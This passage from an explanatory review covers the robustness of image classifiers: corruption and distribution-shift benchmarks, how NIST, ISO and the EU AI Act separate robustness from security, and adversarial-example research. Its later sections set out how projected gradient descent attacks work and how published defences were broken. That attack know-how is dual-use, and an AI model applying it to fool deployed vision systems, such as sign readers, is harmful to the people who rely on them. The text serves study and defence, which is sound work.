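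Two of the models that Saxena and colleagues tested rank differently depending on whether robustness is judged by the average or the largest drop in accuracy. The researchers measured each drop as a share of the benefit of seeing the image, which is the difference between a model's accuracy with the original image and with no image. On MMBench, the question set that depends heavily on pictures, Molmo2-8B lost 4.4% of that benefit on average and InternVL3.5-4B lost 7.7%, so Molmo2-8B looks more robust. But its largest drop under any one setting was 33.9 percentage points, compared with 30.5 for InternVL3.5-4B. Hardly any application could tolerate either of these drops, so a developer would have to fix the weakness or exclude the damaging change from the domain, for instance by making sure that no earlier step in the software resizes images in the way that causes the drop.

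### Accuracy under 75 corruptions

For several years, the standard test of average-case robustness for image classifiers was ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital damage (such as heavy compression). Software generates each corruption with some random variation, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image.

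Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a model's corruption error for one type of corruption as the sum of its error rates at the five severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The division adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 types. A lower mCE is better, and AlexNet's is 100% by definition.

A model can achieve a low mCE by being more accurate on all images, so there is also a relative version, which subtracts each model's error rate on clean images before comparing them. AlexNet mislabelled 43.5% of the clean images, and ResNet-50, a later and much deeper network, mislabelled 23.9%. Suppose that in fog these rates rose to 80% and 60%. The corruption error of ResNet-50 would be 60 / 80 = 75%, which looks like progress. Its relative corruption error would be (60 − 23.9) / (80 − 43.5) = 99%,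 because fog added almost as many errors for ResNet-50 as for AlexNet.

| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the share of corrupted images that models mislabelled fell sharply, but the increase in error caused by corruption did not. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed over those years. Later designs did better. DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but fewer on corrupted ones, so accuracy on clean images cannot explain all the progress. Larger versions of the same design also lost less accuracy to corruption, as with the two ResNeXt networks.

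A second benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures stability using sequences of more than 30 frames in which an image changes very slightly at each step, for example by sliding one pixel to the side. The main score is the probability that the model's label changes from one frame to the next. For ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, this was 15.6% when the image was gradually scaled. Over 30 steps, the label would change between four and five times on average, although a person would see the same picture throughout.

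### Photographs that nobody altered

ImageNet-C uses simulated damage, and a model that performs well in simulated fog may not perform well in a new city. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared synthetic shifts, made by altering existing images, with natural shifts, which come from new, unaltered images. They tested 204 models under 213 conditions. One natural shift was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that some of the same researchers had collected earlier by closely following the original ImageNet procedure.

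ImageNetV2 fits Wing's question only loosely, because no individual input changes. Each test set has its own photographs, so researchers can compare only a model's overall accuracy, not its answers before and after a change. Freiesleben and Grote's analysis easily covers this case, with accuracy as the target and the source of the images as the modifier.

Taori and colleagues gave an example of why comparing accuracy on the new images is not enough. One model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one. Another scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly better on the shifted images, but it has lost 14 points and the first only 5. To separate robustness from accuracy, they fitted a curve β to the results of ordinary models, which gives the shifted accuracy that one would expect from a given standard accuracy. A model's effective robustness is its shifted accuracy minus this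 expected value:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is standard accuracy and acc₂ is shifted accuracy. A model can have a high ρ just because it does badly on the standard test, so they also defined relative robustness, τ, as the shifted accuracy of a model with a robustness technique minus that of the same model without it. A useful technique should make both ρ and τ positive. Training on deliberately altered images often failed to do this. On a set of video frames, models trained this way had an average ρ of 6.7 points, but for one common design the average τ was −8.5, so the versions trained without altered images were more accurate on the shifted frames on average.

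For ordinary models, standard accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and most techniques meant to improve robustness did not raise a model's ImageNetV2 accuracy above that prediction. Training on far more data was the main exception, but the gains were small and uneven. EfficientNet-L2, trained with 300 million additional images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with a predicted loss of 8.6. A ResNet-101 trained on the same collection did slightly worse than predicted, with a ρ just below zero.

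Synthetic tests were poor predictors of robustness to natural changes. Among models other than the ordinary ones, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to worst-case perturbations. Some single corruptions, such as blur and changed brightness, predicted natural robustness better than the average did, but training a model on them brought no substantial gain on new photographs. Taori and colleagues still saw reason to keep synthetic tests, since adversarial examples are a security problem whether or not robustness to them predicts robustness on natural images. But given these results, a good mCE is weak evidence of how a sign reader will perform in a country where nobody has tested it.

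*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) gives "effective robustness" a second meaning, which is accuracy on shifted data divided by standard accuracy. Suppose ordinary models with 60% standard accuracy score 45% on new photographs, and those with 90% score 80%. By the 2020 definition, all of them have an effective robustness of zero. By the 2026 definition, it is 75% for the weaker models and 89% for the stronger ones, so the ratio again mixes robustness with accuracy.

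### Where the benchmarks stand in 2025 and 2026

ImageNet-C has become much easier for vision models, perhaps only partly because they are more robust. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that developers now train these models on huge collections of web images, which include many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. Blur is therefore no longer a shift from such a model's training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich had discouraged researchers from training on the corruptions in the test, but a developer who collects hundreds of millions of images from the web will include many of those corruptions unintentionally.

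Li and colleagues therefore built a test, LAION-C, from six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of other photographs, and another covers it with small patches cut from unrelated pictures. Each distortion has five strengths. The model chooses among 16 broad classes, so random guessing would be correct about 6% of the time. The researchers also tested 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds.

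| Who or what classified the images | Accuracy on LAION-C |
|---|---|
| EVA-G, the best of the models | 67.5% |
| Best human participant | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% |
| Average human participant | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet only | 19.9% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what the newest systems can do. The comparison with people is still striking, because a few years earlier people did far better than models on distorted images. Models and people also tended to fail on different images. Li and colleagues suspect that some models recognise heavily covered objects from the visible bits of background, a kind of robustness that may not last when the background changes.

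Li and colleagues also showed how much training on the test distortions can raise a score. One large model averaged about 57% on LAION-C, and about 88% after further training on other images with the same six distortions. They did this training to check that the distorted images still contained enough information to classify them, and they advise against using LAION-C for training. The result also illustrates how a high score on a well-known corruption benchmark can come from familiarity with the corruptions. Even LAION-C measures average-case robustness, because its patches land at random, whereas an attacker would choose where to put them.

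Researchers still use the older tests but now tend to add others. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports mean corruption error on ImageNet-C along with results on two successors, one with ten new corruptions and one with twelve based on three-dimensional effects. *CNS-Bench* (2025) lets testers increase a shift gradually, for example from a photograph towards a cartoon, and record where a model fails. Larger models were more robust there, partly because they were more accurate to begin with, much as Taori and colleagues had found. But accuracy did not fully explain robustness, since the modern network ConvNeXt was less robust than DeiT3 despite being more accurate on ordinary images.

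Other recent work measures how changes in the input affect properties other than accuracy. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) uses ImageNet-C and several natural shifts to test how well a method can separate a classifier's correct answers from its mistakes. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) measures calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. On ImageNet-C, older models became badly overconfident, while more recent ones stayed well calibrated. A model that stays calibrated may still lose accuracy, but its confidence can show when it is less reliable. For example, if a car's accuracy on stop signs falls from 99% to 70% in fog and its confidence falls to match, the driving software can use the lower confidence as a signal to slow down.

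## Do standards and laws define the two properties in the same way?

Official documents mostly describe robustness in similar words, as keeping up performance when circumstances change, but they differ on whether deliberate attacks fall under robustness or security. US government guidance puts adversarial examples under security. The European Union's ethics guidelines treat security as part of robustness. The EU's AI Act lists the two side by side and covers accidents and attackers in separate paragraphs. Of these, only the AI Act is binding law, so its choice of label can also affect what a developer has to do.

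### The official definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 as voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) takes its definition of robustness from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary of trustworthiness. ISO and IEC are international bodies that write technical standards, which companies follow by choice unless a contract or law requires them to. They also publish ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms, ISO/IEC TR 24028, an overview of trustworthiness in AI, and the ISO/IEC 24029 series on assessing the robustness of neural networks.

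In 2019, a group of experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles. Both are non-binding. The AI Act followed in 2024. Its Article 15 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or act as safety components in infrastructure. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as amended in July 2026.

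| Document | Wording or content | Where attacks belong |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022) | A robust system can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances" | The definition of robustness does not mention attackers |
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | The same, but "under any circumstances" | Read literally, "any" includes attacks |
| ISO/IEC TR 24028 (2020) | Overview of threats to trustworthiness and of remedies | Adversarial attacks and model theft are security threats |
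| ISO/IEC 24029 series (from 2021) | Methods for testing and proving the robustness of neural networks | A proof covers every change in a stated range, whoever causes it |
| NIST framework 1.0 (2023) | Robustness as in TS 5723; secure systems "maintain confidentiality, integrity, and availability" | Under "secure and resilient", apart from robustness |
| EU expert group (2019) | "Technical robustness and safety" | "Resilience to attack and security" is a part of technical robustness |
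| OECD principles (2019) | AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe" | One principle covers all three |
| AI Act, Article 15 (2024) | "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies"; "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" | In a paragraph of their own, under cybersecurity |

These documents define robustness by whether the system still performs or functions properly, whereas Wing's question defines it as sensitivity. Under the documents' definitions, a changed label matters only if it makes the system perform worse. NIST also treats "robustness" and "generalizability" as the same thing, so its definition also covers new photographs from a new city, even though nobody has altered any image.

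The difference between "a variety of" and "any" circumstances matters if one takes the words literally. No system performs equally well under every possible condition, as Freiesleben and Grote point out, so no system is robust in the sense of ISO/IEC 22989. Almost any system could be robust in the sense of TS 5723, because a tester could choose a few mild conditions and call them a variety. "Maintain its level" also leaves unclear how much loss is tolerable. In the tests by Lazar and colleagues, the share of missed signs was 0.2 percentage points higher in fog than in clear weather, a relative increase of nearly 40%. Engineers could disagree about whether the system had maintained its level of performance.

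NIST leaves such decisions, including the choice of metrics and thresholds, to human judgment. It also expects a robust system to limit harm to people in settings that its developers did not foresee, which is a different aim from steady performance. A car that slows to walking pace in thick fog performs worse as transport, but it is less likely to hit anyone.

### Is an attack a security problem or a robustness problem?

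NIST groups the characteristics of trustworthy AI under seven headings. Robustness, accuracy and reliability come under "valid and reliable", which NIST considers necessary for trustworthiness and the base for the other characteristics. Adversarial examples come under "secure and resilient", along with data poisoning (tampering with training data) and the theft of models. A company that followed this scheme would probably have its accuracy team test its sign classifier in fog and its security team test it with stickers. This division is sensible because the security team has more practice in thinking like an attacker.

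The definitions do not make this distinction, however. Stickers on a sign are one of "a variety of circumstances", so a classifier fooled by them has failed to be robust in the sense NIST adopts. NIST describes secure systems as those with protections that prevent unauthorised access and use, but an attacker with stickers needs no access to the car. By NIST's definitions, the stickers therefore fit robustness better than security.

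Fog can also count as a security problem under NIST's definitions. NIST says that security includes resilience, and it calls systems resilient if they can withstand "unexpected changes in their environment or use". A sudden bank of fog is such a change. NIST acknowledges part of the overlap, noting that resilience "relates to robustness" and extends to adversarial use. A developer therefore could not rely on NIST's headings to decide which property a given failure violates, though they are useful for organising work.

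The EU expert group avoided the problem by using "technical robustness" in a broader sense, close to "sturdiness". Technical robustness and safety is the second of its seven requirements, and covers resilience to attack and security, fallback plans and general safety, accuracy, and reliability and reproducibility. The guidelines mention attacks on a system's data, on its infrastructure and on the model itself, such as "model leakage". If a car company's classifier weights are stolen, the company has fallen short on technical robustness, even though the classifier works as before.

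This broad usage continues in writing on the AI Act. The *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a suite of tests for language models based on the Act, starts from six ethical principles, the second of which is again technical robustness and safety. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) uses the same name for all of Article 15. It describes a single property that includes reliable operation, resistance to manipulation and safe recovery from failure. It also matches this property with ways to check it, such as chaos engineering, in which testers inject faults into a copy of the working environment to see whether the system copes.

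Article 15(1) of the Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the system's "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Both paragraphs use the word "resilient", so the Act distinguishes cybersecurity from robustness mainly by the presence of an attacker.

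The two paragraphs differ in strength. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, but simply "resilient" to attackers. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes an earlier draft without this qualification, in which systems "shall be resilient as regards errors, faults or inconsistencies". Adding "as possible" could weaken the duty by excusing errors that nobody could have prevented, or strengthen it by requiring a provider to do everything possible. The first reading seems more natural given the draft, but the text allows either.

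Under paragraph 4 of Article 15, a provider may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backups and fail-safe plans. A backup such as a stored map can keep a car safe when its sign classifier is wrong, even though the classifier remains just as sensitive to fog. Robustness in Article 15 is therefore a property of the whole system, so a poor result on a benchmark like ImageNet-C does not by itself show that a provider has broken the law.

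### Three failures under each scheme

The examples of the foggy sign, the sign with stickers and the stolen weights show where the schemes differ. The table's ISO/IEC row combines the definition of robustness from ISO/IEC 22989 with the security threats from TR 24028.

| Scheme | Foggy sign | Sign with stickers | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing's questions | Robustness | Robustness and security | Security |
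| ISO/IEC | Robustness | Robustness and security | Security |
| NIST | Robustness (and resilience, if the fog is unexpected) | Security | Security |
| EU expert group | Technical robustness | Technical robustness | Technical robustness |
| OECD | "Robustness, security and safety" | The same principle | The same principle |
| Article 15 | Robustness | Cybersecurity | Unclear, perhaps cybersecurity |

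Only Article 15 attaches legal duties to these labels, and it does not apply directly to cars. The Act places vehicle legislation in a separate part of its annex on regulated products. For products in that part, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules under the existing legislation. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) traces this obligation to Articles 102 to 109. Article 15's requirements will therefore apply to car makers only through vehicle rules, if at all.

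Article 15 applies directly to safety components of critical infrastructure, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives transport as an example. Suppose a road authority buys a system that uses roadside cameras to read temporary speed limits at roadworks and sets the warning lights to match. The company that supplies the system is the provider, and the road authority is the deployer.

If fog counts as an error or inconsistency in the environment, the provider must make the system as resilient to it as possible. The general duty in paragraph 1 to achieve an appropriate level of robustness applies either way. Article 9 of the Act requires testing before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so the provider must decide in advance how many misread signs are too many. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of robustness tested and any foreseeable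 circumstances that may affect it, which would include fog. If the provider later has reason to think the system does not comply, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately.

Stickers meant to fool the classifier fall under paragraph 5, which lists "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" among the attacks that a provider must address. The provider's measures must, where appropriate, prevent, detect and respond to such attacks, so hardening the classifier alone may not be enough. The duties to test, inform and correct also apply. But a probabilistic threshold suits fog better than stickers, because an attacker can deliberately cause a failure that would otherwise be rare.

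Whether paragraph 4 or paragraph 5 applies depends on intent. A misreading caused by a shadow comes under paragraph 4 if a tree cast the shadow, and under paragraph 5 if a person cast it to fool the system. A provider that plans for both cases will usually not need to know which one occurred.

The label matters more when the provider has to demonstrate compliance. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) sets out the recitals (explanatory passages in the preamble) behind Article 15. One of them concerns products that also fall under the EU's general cybersecurity rules for products with digital elements. Their makers may show that they meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the essential requirements of those rules, but this does not affect the requirements on robustness and accuracy. The provider therefore needs separate evidence of resistance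 to stickers if that is a matter of robustness, as Wing's question would suggest, rather than cybersecurity.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" leaves another gap. A technician at the road authority who covers a camera lens to avoid a traffic jam is authorised and arguably not a third party. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reads robustness in Article 15 as covering deliberate attempts by "users or third parties" to subvert a system's safeguards, which goes further than the wording of paragraph 5. Covering the lens might instead come under Article 9, which requires providers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

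**Stolen weights.** Copying a model's weights does not alter the system's use, outputs or performance. *Regulating AI Agents* therefore concludes that Article 15 concerns how systems behave under attempted interference, not the theft or copying of the model. For legal analysis of the article, it cites a 2025 study by Nolte and colleagues, who find that robustness and cybersecurity in the Act both require resilience against disruptions to performance. Theft is hard to fit under that reading too.

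The text also supports the opposite view. The list of attacks at the end of paragraph 5 includes "confidentiality attacks", and paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity without limiting it to protection against interference. Theft can also lead to interference, since stolen weights make it easier to find stickers that work. A cautious provider would therefore protect the weights, but a regulator would have a less certain case for penalising a provider over stolen weights than over stickers.

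The Act is clearer about the largest models. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", as quoted in the *COMPL-AI Framework*. *Regulating AI Agents* describes the rules at this level as protecting the model itself. A classifier that only reads road signs is not a general-purpose model, so Article 55 does not cover it. Under the NIST framework, theft of the classifier would still be a security concern, because NIST lists model theft as a common concern for any AI system.

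### What changed in 2026

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 of its framework for public comment, titled *SI Risk Management Framework*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence". Compton (2026) reported in September that President Trump had signed an executive order making this the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, according to Giella (2026).

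Most people in the field use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, but the new federal documents use it in place of "AI". A draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that NIST (2026) published in November does the same, so a reader who searches these drafts for "AI" may miss passages that apply to ordinary systems.

In the EU, the main change was to the timetable, and the wording of Article 15(4) and (5) of the AI Act stayed the same. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for many high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and dated 8 July, amended the Act. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives 24 July for the regulation's publication and 27 July for its entry into force, six days before the old deadline.

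| Type of high-risk system | Article 15 was to apply from | Article 15 now applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in listed fields, such as employment, education or road traffic | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

So no provider has to comply with Article 15 yet, and the roadworks system would have to from December 2027. Some systems may stay outside the rules for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendments also clarify a grace period for systems already on the market. Under the original Act, the high-risk rules applied to such systems only after a significant change in their design, with a separate deadline for those intended for public authorities.

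The amendments also narrowed the meaning of "safety component", which is part of the test for whether a system is high-risk. The preamble of the European Union regulation applies the term to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and excludes those that serve only convenience, efficiency or assistance to users. If the road authority used its cameras only to count cars and plan roadworks, they would probably fall outside the definition. But the amended Article 6 adds that a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, so a provider cannot escape Article 15 just by describing its warning lights as a convenience for drivers.

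One official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The Act relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026, but it covers quality management in companies that provide AI systems. The others, including those for Article 15, were still in development.

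### How robust is "appropriate"?

Until those standards exist, a provider has little official guidance on what "an appropriate level" of robustness means. The recitals refer to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, but neither provides a number. The state of the art is also an awkward measure for robustness to attacks. If the best known defence against stickers still fails one time in five, a provider could match the state of the art and still have a system that few people would call "resilient", which is what paragraph 5 requires.

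*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that the Act needs detailed standards to complement it, but accepts that general wording is consistent with a law meant for all kinds of AI. General wording is partly justified because Article 15 has to cover both software that sorts job applications and software that assists in surgery, and any single threshold would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. Legislators would also struggle to keep a list of perturbations up to date. Developers can train for a known test, as they can with LAION-C, and attackers can look for what the list omits.

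However, the general wording of Article 15 leaves several questions open, which are easier to see using Freiesleben and Grote's four parts of a robustness claim: target, modifier, domain and tolerance. The Article defines the target only loosely, as performance, and the modifier as anything that causes an error, fault or inconsistency. It specifies no domain, so a provider cannot tell whether it has to test in the thickest fog of the past decade or only in typical November weather. Instead of a tolerance, it uses "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible", which may conflict because it may be possible to make a system much more resilient than its purpose requires.

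Article 15 also treats the measurement of its three qualities unevenly. Paragraph 2 has the Commission encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, along with "any other relevant performance metrics", but does not mention cybersecurity by name. Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare levels and metrics only for accuracy. Article 13 partly compensates by requiring the instructions to include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested. Avižienis and colleagues doubted in 2004 that anyone could put a meaningful probability on security, and a provider that must now state a level of cybersecurity faces a similar problem.

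For now, the provider largely sets its own domain and tolerance. The Act makes them harder to change later, because the provider has to define its thresholds before testing and report the results to its customers. A road authority could still have trouble comparing two offers. One provider might report 99% accuracy in light simulated fog, and another 96% in dense fog filmed on a motorway. The second system could easily be better, but the authority would need results from a common test to know.

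## How does adversarial robustness research join attack and input change?

Researchers have built a common test for one kind of attack, which a road authority could use to compare two sign readers. The test describes the attacker almost entirely by the changes the attacker may make to the input, and assumes the attacker always picks the most damaging one. A system is secure against such an attacker if its worst-case sensitivity is low, meaning that even the worst allowed change does little harm.

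### The attacker as a maximum

In this research, the core of a threat model is a set of allowed perturbations, S. For small colour photographs, S often contains every change that moves each brightness value by at most 8 steps out of 255. This limit is an L∞ distance of 8/255, or about 0.03, and people barely notice most changes of this size. An image is safe if no perturbation in S makes the model mislabel it. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly and that are safe.

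The definition assumes that the attacker has already found the best move, so nobody has to estimate the attacker's skill, budget or patience. Repeated attempts, which make a 1% attack success rate misleading, don't matter either, because if an image is safe, every attempt within S will fail. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the target is accuracy, the modifier is the input and the domain is S, so a claim about an attacker has become an ordinary claim about robustness.

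Wang and colleagues observe that researchers often treat robustness and security as equivalent, particularly in work on adversarial examples. The two are equivalent only if the attacker stays within S, the set of allowed input changes, which excludes stickers on a stop sign.

### From spam filters to photographs

People attacked learned models through their inputs well before anyone tried it on photographs. In the early 2000s, spam filters learned from examples which words were typical of unwanted email, and senders responded by misspelling those words or adding harmless ones. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), by Marco Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, classifies such attacks by whether the attacker tampers with the training data or only exploits the finished model, whether the aim is to get something harmful through or to have legitimate messages blocked,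 and whether the attacker has a specific target.

A spammer can rewrite a message heavily as long as people still understand it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that image classifiers could fail even after changes that people could not see. This puzzled them, since a network that does well on new photographs ought to do well on near-copies of them. They suggested that adversarial inputs might resemble the rational numbers. Each would be so improbable that test sets almost never contain one, but together they would be so dense that one lies near virtually every test image.

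Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, so many tiny changes add up, as in the earlier example of a score over 1,000 inputs. They thought this also explained why one adversarial image often fools several networks with different designs and training data. If a model is nearly linear, a single calculation is enough to find a damaging change, which shifts every input value by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the model's error. When they added images altered in this way to the training data of a network that reads handwritten digits, its error rate on the test set fell.

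### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. The developer looks for the weights that solve

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's weights, which the developer chooses |
| x, y | An image and its correct label |
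| δ | A perturbation, which the attacker chooses after seeing θ, x and y |
| S | The set of allowed perturbations |
| L | The loss, a number that is larger the less probability the model gives to the correct label |
| E | The average over all pairs (x, y) that the model may meet |
| ρ(θ) | The average loss when the attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image |

A common choice for L is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The loss is 0.01 if p is 0.99, and 3.0 if p is 0.05. The attacker solves the inner maximization problem, and the developer solves the outer minimization problem.

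Of two models, the one with the lower average loss over S can have the higher worst loss, as with the vision-language models compared earlier. The other model is then better by the min-max objective. Mądry and colleagues trace such objectives to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

Adversarial training solves the problem approximately. In the experiments by Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, it worked as follows:

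1. The program takes a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. It shifts each image to a random starting point within S.
3. It calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a slight change in each brightness value, and moves every value by 2 steps (out of 255) in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than 8 steps from the original, the program sets it back to the limit.
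5. It does steps 3 and 4 seven times in all.
6. It adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.
7. It moves on to the next batch and computes new perturbations, because the old ones exploited weights that have since changed.

Steps 2 to 5 are an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which adjusting the weights on the worst-case images, as in step 6, lowers the worst-case loss itself. These networks do not strictly meet those conditions, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

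A very low ρ(θ) would guarantee that hardly any allowed attack works, but only if the program finds the maximum, and PGD may miss it. Mądry and colleagues checked this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, and compared this limit on the attacker to the limit on computing power that cryptography assumes. Their experiments could not rule out a rare, much worse perturbation that PGD never reaches.

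| Test of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| One-step attack | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |

With ordinary training, the same design reached 95.2% accuracy without an attack. Mądry and colleagues called the network's robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory". The network was less robust to attackers who had its weights than to those who had only a similar network, which is one reason theft of the weights matters.

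Robustness depended heavily on the strength of the attack used in training, and also on the size of the network. Networks trained only on one-step attacks with these limits learned to recognise that narrow kind of change and had no resistance to PGD. Some small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although they could learn to classify ordinary images well.

### Why so many defences failed

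Failed attacks cannot prove that an image is safe, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit that a better attack can only lower. For several years, many published defences looked strong mainly because they were tested against weak attacks.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were meant to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, which stop an attack like PGD from finding damaging input changes even though those changes still exist.

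For example, a defence might round each brightness value to the nearest tenth before passing it to the model. A slight change then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. A change large enough to push values over a rounding threshold can still fool the model. Other defences obfuscated the gradient by adding randomness, which changed its direction each time, or by using such long chains of calculation that it shrank to almost zero or became extremely large.

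Athalye and colleagues designed attacks for each of these cases. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially, within the limits that the original papers set. Of the six, four fell to 0% accuracy and two to 5% and 9%. The partially defeated defence, tested on handwritten digits, kept 55%. Some of the defences were originally combined with adversarial training, which these figures leave out. Two other defences did not rely on obfuscated gradients. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, and a related method kept 15% against perturbations about half as large.

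Simple checks would have raised doubts about some of the failed defences. If the attacker may change an image without limit, accuracy should fall to zero, so any higher accuracy is evidence that the attack is broken. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses. An attacker who has the model's weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't. Mądry and colleagues had already noticed an impossible result in an earlier paper, which reported 70% accuracy when every pixel could change by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is impossible because a change of just over 0.5 is enough to turn any image a uniform grey.

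By 2020 researchers knew that they should test a defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented 13 defences from leading conferences, even though the researchers who proposed them had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all 13. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need careful tuning to the defence.

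In 2017, Carlini and Wagner had also evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. Together, the three projects at least partly defeated 30 of 32 defences. That is not an estimate of how often defences fail in general, because the 13, at least, were chosen to illustrate different strategies. But specialists had proposed all 32, and many had passed expert review.

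A designer who fails to break their own defence may not have tried the right attack, and has little incentive to keep looking. It seems reasonable to discount a claim of robustness until someone with no stake in the defence has made a serious effort to break it.

Independent testers can also make mistakes, sometimes making a defence look weaker than it is. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retested a defence that combines a network's internal results at several noisy image resolutions. Some of them had published an earlier version of the retest in which a bug made the perturbations ten times larger than the defence allowed. In the corrected version, which adds results from a separate evaluation, the defence's robust accuracy still fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar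 collection with 100 classes.

### A standard test with four attacks

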